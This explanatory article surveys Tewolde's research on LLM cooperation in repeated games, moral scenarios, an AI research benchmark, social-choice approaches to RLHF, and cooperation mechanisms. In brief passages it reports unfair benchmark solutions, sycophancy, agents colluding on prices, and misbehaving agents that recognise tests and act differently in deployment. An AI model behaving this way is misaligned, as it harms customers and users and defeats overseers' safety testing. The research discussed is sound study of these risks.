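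The written reasoning of the immune models contained more forward-looking language, so the researchers tested whether such reasoning protects cooperation. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, whose cooperation had declined in all four games, on selected reasoning from the public goods game that focused on the long term. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game. It also rose in the games not used in training, from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma.

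This shows that the decline is reversible but is weaker evidence about the cause. About 98% of the selected reasoning ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned only a general habit of cooperating, which would carry over to other games just as well as foresight would.

In a second test, the researchers kept the trust game's record at 80 rounds but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so the main problem was what the record contained, not the length of the prompt. An early defection could lead to retaliation that then filled the record with more defections. Some of the models' reaction to the record is reasonable, since a player who sees dozens of defections has good reason to distrust the other.

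Written reasoning often made the decline in cooperation worse. The most extreme case was a game in which Llama-3.3-70B, given 80 rounds of history, cooperated 100% of the time when it answered directly and 7% when it reasoned first.

Tewolde and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues, although Tewolde and colleagues found that repetition worked about equally well in the prisoner's dilemma whether models saw two, three or four past rounds. All of those windows are short, and Liu and colleagues found that models affected by window length usually cooperated most with five rounds or fewer. Five of the seven models Liu and colleagues tested cooperated almost perfectly in the prisoner's dilemma at every length from one round to 80. The two studies also used different models and different chances of another round.

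The finding resembles the proof by Berker, Tewolde and others that a better memory can leave players worse off, but the causes differ. In the proof, perfectly rational players lose a reason to trust each other, whereas the language models respond poorly to evidence they already have.

### Moral language and self-interest

In an earlier study, *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tried to influence behavior by changing the story but not the rules. They built a simulation called MoralSim, in which the selfish move is also plainly unethical. Tewolde is third of the six authors.

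In one scenario, two companies that train language models choose each month whether to use data that violates people's privacy. A company that does so alone wins 75% of the users, but if both do it, the scandal shrinks the market for both. The other scenarios involve environmentally harmful production and honest reporting between business partners. Each scenario is presented as a prisoner's dilemma and as a public goods game, alongside a neutral version with no moral content. The prompts didn't tell the models what to aim for, unlike those in the later work on mechanisms.

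The researchers tested nine models, mostly against opponents that always cooperated or always defected. Averaged over the moral scenarios, the share of moral actions ranged from 7.9% for Qwen-3-235B to 76.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Moral language made every model more cooperative. GPT-4o, for example, went from 20% in the neutral version to 68%, which lowered its payoff from 80% to 32% of the possible range.

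Models behaved less morally in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game, and less morally when a low payoff could end the game for them. They were usually most ethical toward a business partner and least ethical about the privacy of users, who weren't players in the game. Rewording the prompts changed GPT-4o's and DeepSeek-R1's scores by only about two percentage points on average, so the phrasing probably doesn't explain these differences.

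Cooperation counts as moral in these scores even against an opponent who always defects, as half of the fixed opponents did. An agent that copied its partner's last move would therefore score roughly 50%, though many people would consider its behavior fair. The very low scores are harder to excuse, since they require defecting against partners who always cooperate.

### A benchmark for AI researchers

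AIRS-Bench, which dates from Tewolde's time at Meta, is a set of research tasks for AI agents and isn't about cooperation. He is listed 17th of 37 authors, and the list doesn't show what he contributed.

In their February 2026 paper, Lupidi and colleagues tested agents on 20 tasks from 17 published papers, on subjects that include molecules, code and time series. For each task, an agent gets a problem, a dataset and a way to measure success, but no starter code. It has 24 hours on one high-end graphics processor to write a program that trains a model, and the researchers compare the result with the best published one. Agents beat the best human result on four tasks and fell short on the other sixteen.

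Later agents have done better. The system in *AIRA₂* (March 2026) beat the best published results on six of the 20 tasks. It got a perfect score on a language task, but according to the paper, such scores usually come from unfair solutions. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) added a language model to pick the most promising experiments before the agent runs them. This raised an agent's average score from 0.684 to as much as 0.729, on a scale where 1 matches the best published result, and set new records on two tasks.

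## Arguments about alignment and safe interaction

Tewolde's proofs and experiments mostly take an agent's goals as given. In a position paper for the 2024 ICML conference, he and eleven co-authors asked where a chatbot's goals should come from when people disagree. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) argues that developers should borrow from the study of voting. The paper grew out of a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023, and Tewolde's co-authors include the AI researcher Stuart Russell, philosophers and a mathematician. The names are listed alphabetically, so their order doesn't indicate how much Tewolde contributed.

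### Training on feedback from people who disagree

Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the basic version, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then adjust the chatbot so its answers score higher.

This method assumes that the answers have one true scoring, which raters report with some random error. That is reasonable when raters share a standard and make mistakes in applying it. But when they disagree about values, there may be no true scoring to recover, and training the reward model amounts to choosing a compromise between the raters.

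Suppose 100 raters rank three answers as follows.

| Number of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | A | B | C |
| 49 | B | C | A |

Of the 100 raters, 51 rank A first and B second, and the other 49 rank B first and A last. A wins by majority because 51 raters prefer it to each of the other answers. The Borda count instead gives an answer 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place. B wins under this rule, with 51 + 49 × 2 = 149 points to A's 51 × 2 = 102.

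*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof that standard reward learning gives the same result as the Borda count when data is unlimited and the reward model can give each answer any score. The Borda count reflects how often raters prefer an answer to a randomly chosen alternative, which here is 74.5% of the time for B and 51% for A. However, some developers first replace the raters' choices on each pair with the majority's choice, to remove noise. A then ranks first because a majority prefers it to each of the other two answers, so this routine data-cleaning step can change which answer the chatbot learns to give.

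The example also shows how a near-duplicate can change the winner. Every rater puts B and C next to each other, as they might if C were a slightly worse paraphrase of B. Without C, A beats B by 51 points to 49. Adding C reverses the result, even though no rater prefers it to B. Conitzer and colleagues consider this flaw important for chatbots because language models often produce several versions of the same answer.

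### Who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it

Conitzer and colleagues consider whom developers should consult about an AI system, starting with everyone it will affect. Developers can't ask all of these people, but they could draw a representative sample, as organizers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect raters or delegate their say to someone else. The projects that Conitzer and colleagues cite had mostly recruited raters through commercial platforms such as Mechanical Turk.

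Feedback should be natural to give, informative about people's values and usable in training. Having people sort answers alphabetically would be easy and usable but uninformative. Written comments are easy to give and informative, but the training methods of the time couldn't use them directly. The paper therefore suggests training a language model to turn comments into ratings.

One proposal for combining the feedback is to have a jury rank the answers to each prompt and to merge the rankings with an explicit voting rule before training the reward model. Another is to train a model that predicts how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer. Developers could then simulate a representative population and combine its predicted ratings. The predictions may be least accurate for groups that supplied few of the original ratings.

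The co-authors expect this approach to produce fairer systems that have fewer blind spots and that people are more willing to accept. In a short talk, *Game Theory and Social Choice for Cooperative AI*, Conitzer (2024) added that the approach would make systems safer if done well. The position paper has no experiments, so these are predictions.

### Objections, replies and later work

One objection is that perfect voting rules don't exist. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for merging rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions without making one person a dictator. One condition is that the collective order of A and B must depend only on how people rank those two. Conitzer and colleagues reply that one can relax this condition, which makes many rules available. But then someone has to choose among them, and in the paper's example,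 with 23 voters and three options, three well-known rules each pick a different winner. The choice was still open two years later, when Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, wrote that it "remains unclear" what should replace standard RLHF.

Raters might also misreport their views. Suppose three raters privately score an answer 3, 6 and 6, for an average of 5. The first rater can report 0 instead, which pulls the average down to 4, closer to the 3 the rater wants. The median is 6 either way, so using it removes the incentive to exaggerate. The median works for ratings on a single scale. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, for a broader class of preferences, following one randomly chosen rater also leaves nobody with a reason to lie.

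Combining consistent judgments can also produce a contradiction. Suppose raters agree that a chatbot should give an answer only if it is both safe and helpful. One rater thinks an answer is safe but unhelpful, another thinks it is helpful but unsafe, and a third thinks it is both safe and helpful. Most raters then consider the answer safe and most consider it helpful, but most would withhold it. The position paper's remedy is to pick the consistent set of judgments closest to the raters' reports. If the closest set is the one that changes the fewest judgments, three sets tie in this example, so the developers would also need a way to break ties.

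Which raters to choose is harder to settle, because it depends on what raters are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes one view that treats their judgments as evidence about a question, which favors choosing raters for their expertise. That works better for medical questions than for disputes about values, where there is a stronger case for a representative sample. Conitzer and colleagues accept that some raters' votes might count for more, but leave the question open.

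They address cost only indirectly, through sampling and simulated ratings. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, estimate that representing the world's population would take 10 million to 100 million samples of feedback, while developers typically collect 1,000 to 10,000. This gap is due less to the size of the population than to the vast range of questions chatbots face, since people may divide differently on each. On a single question, a poll of about a thousand people can represent a whole country fairly well.

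Asking raters better questions could make up for some of the missing data. If each rater compares only one pair of answers, developers can't tell whether a population is indifferent between two answers or evenly split between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain assumptions, a second comparison from each rater can be enough to distinguish the two cases.

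Researchers have started to turn the proposal into training methods. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, designed training objectives that correspond to different voting rules and tested them on synthetic data. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports that a method based on two voting rules ranked answers better than comparing random pairs did, though this was with a virtually unlimited budget for ratings. Wojtowicz and colleagues compared ways of combining real people's preferences about kidney allocation, food charity, chatbot answers and trolley problems. These studies make the proposal more practical, but they still fall short of training a widely used chatbot this way.

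In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that combined human preferences are the wrong target, because people often reward answers that flatter them or confirm their mistakes. They want developers to require competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to accommodate different values only within those limits. This is a serious problem for the claim that diverse feedback makes systems more accurate. Diversity helps when people make different mistakes, but no voting rule can correct a mistake that nearly everyone shares. Under their proposal, though, someone still has to decide what counts as honest or lawful in hard cases, and people will disagree about that too.

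In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors propose that people agree on norms for each of many AI systems, instead of aligning one powerful system with humanity's combined preferences. Conitzer and colleagues also consider having several systems, so that a minority doesn't have to accept the majority's choice, but they warn that systems with different goals could come into conflict.

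### Why selfish agents need better rules

Aligning each system with people's values wouldn't be enough to prevent such conflict. In his 2024 talk, Conitzer described a game between two AI agents whose goals each match humanity's almost exactly. The small differences between them make the game's only equilibrium terrible for both agents and for people.

One response is to make the agents nicer, by telling them to care about others or by training them on moral decisions. Tewolde and colleagues argue against relying on this in *CoopEval*, their comparison of four cooperation mechanisms. It works only if users or developers choose it, and someone who sends an agent to negotiate may prefer a ruthless one. The pressure to perform well also works against it. Earlier studies found that models trained to reason were less cooperative, and agents that learn independently in one-shot social dilemmas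 tend to end up defecting, because defecting gives them a higher payoff.

The team therefore looks for rules that make cooperation worthwhile even for a perfectly selfish agent. The mechanisms it studies leave players free to act as they would have without them, and add no points to the game from outside. Many have familiar counterparts, such as public reviews, which help strangers decide whom to trust, and navigation apps, which can coordinate the routes of drivers who delegate the choice to them.

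The argument is convincing where agents compete and users can switch to whichever performs best. In the team's simulation of this, models that cooperated without any mechanism lost users to those that didn't. But someone has to set up the mechanisms and often enforce them, and everyone defecting remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. An agent with some concern for others might help a group reach the better equilibrium, and would still behave decently where there is no mechanism. The two approaches are compatible, and Tewolde and colleagues describe theirs as "orthogonal" to prosocial prompting and training.

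They also warn that cooperation between agents can be collusion against everyone else. Suppose two AI agents set prices for rival shops. If both keep prices high, each shop earns 2. If both cut prices, each earns 1. If only one cuts its price, that shop earns 3 and the other earns nothing. This is the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, with high prices as the cooperative move. Repeating the game can sustain high prices, which benefits the shops but makes their customers pay more.

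The theorem behind the mechanisms also applies here. It guarantees an equilibrium that every *player* prefers, but the customers aren't players. Whether a mechanism is good for society therefore depends on whom the game leaves out. The paper recommends using the research cautiously but proposes no specific safeguard.

### Why some AI systems should forget

In their benchmark paper on players with imperfect recall, Tewolde and colleagues give several practical reasons to build or study software that forgets.

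Privacy is the most direct reason for an AI system to forget information. Potential blood donors, for example, may not tell a medical system that they have HIV unless they know it will delete the information. European data protection law also includes a "right to be forgotten".

Forgetting could help inventors too. An inventor often has to reveal an idea to get funding, but an investor who has heard it could use it without paying. Arrow described this problem in 1962, and other researchers have since studied whether an AI agent that forgets could decide for the investor. Like Alice with her investment bot, the inventor needs good reason to believe that the agent really forgets.

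Forgetful players are worth studying as models of teams, even if there is no reason to build them. Suppose two robots with perfect memory search different parts of a building without radio contact. They share a goal, but neither knows what the other has found. One can treat them as a single player who forgets what it saw in one part of the building before making decisions in the other. Methods for forgetful players can then help find a good joint plan for the robots.

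Forgetting also matters for safety tests in simulation, like those in the benchmark. Repeated tests are likely to expose an agent that often misbehaves, but only if it can't tell testing from deployment. This condition is hard to meet, because an agent with no memory of earlier tests might still recognize a test from its content.

### Tewolde's stated aims

In his January 2025 fellowship biography for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Tewolde wrote that he wants to understand how AI and humans can achieve "better (social) outcomes in strategic interactions with other agents". This aim covers much of his work on cooperation. He has made no known public statements on AI timelines, extinction risk or regulation.
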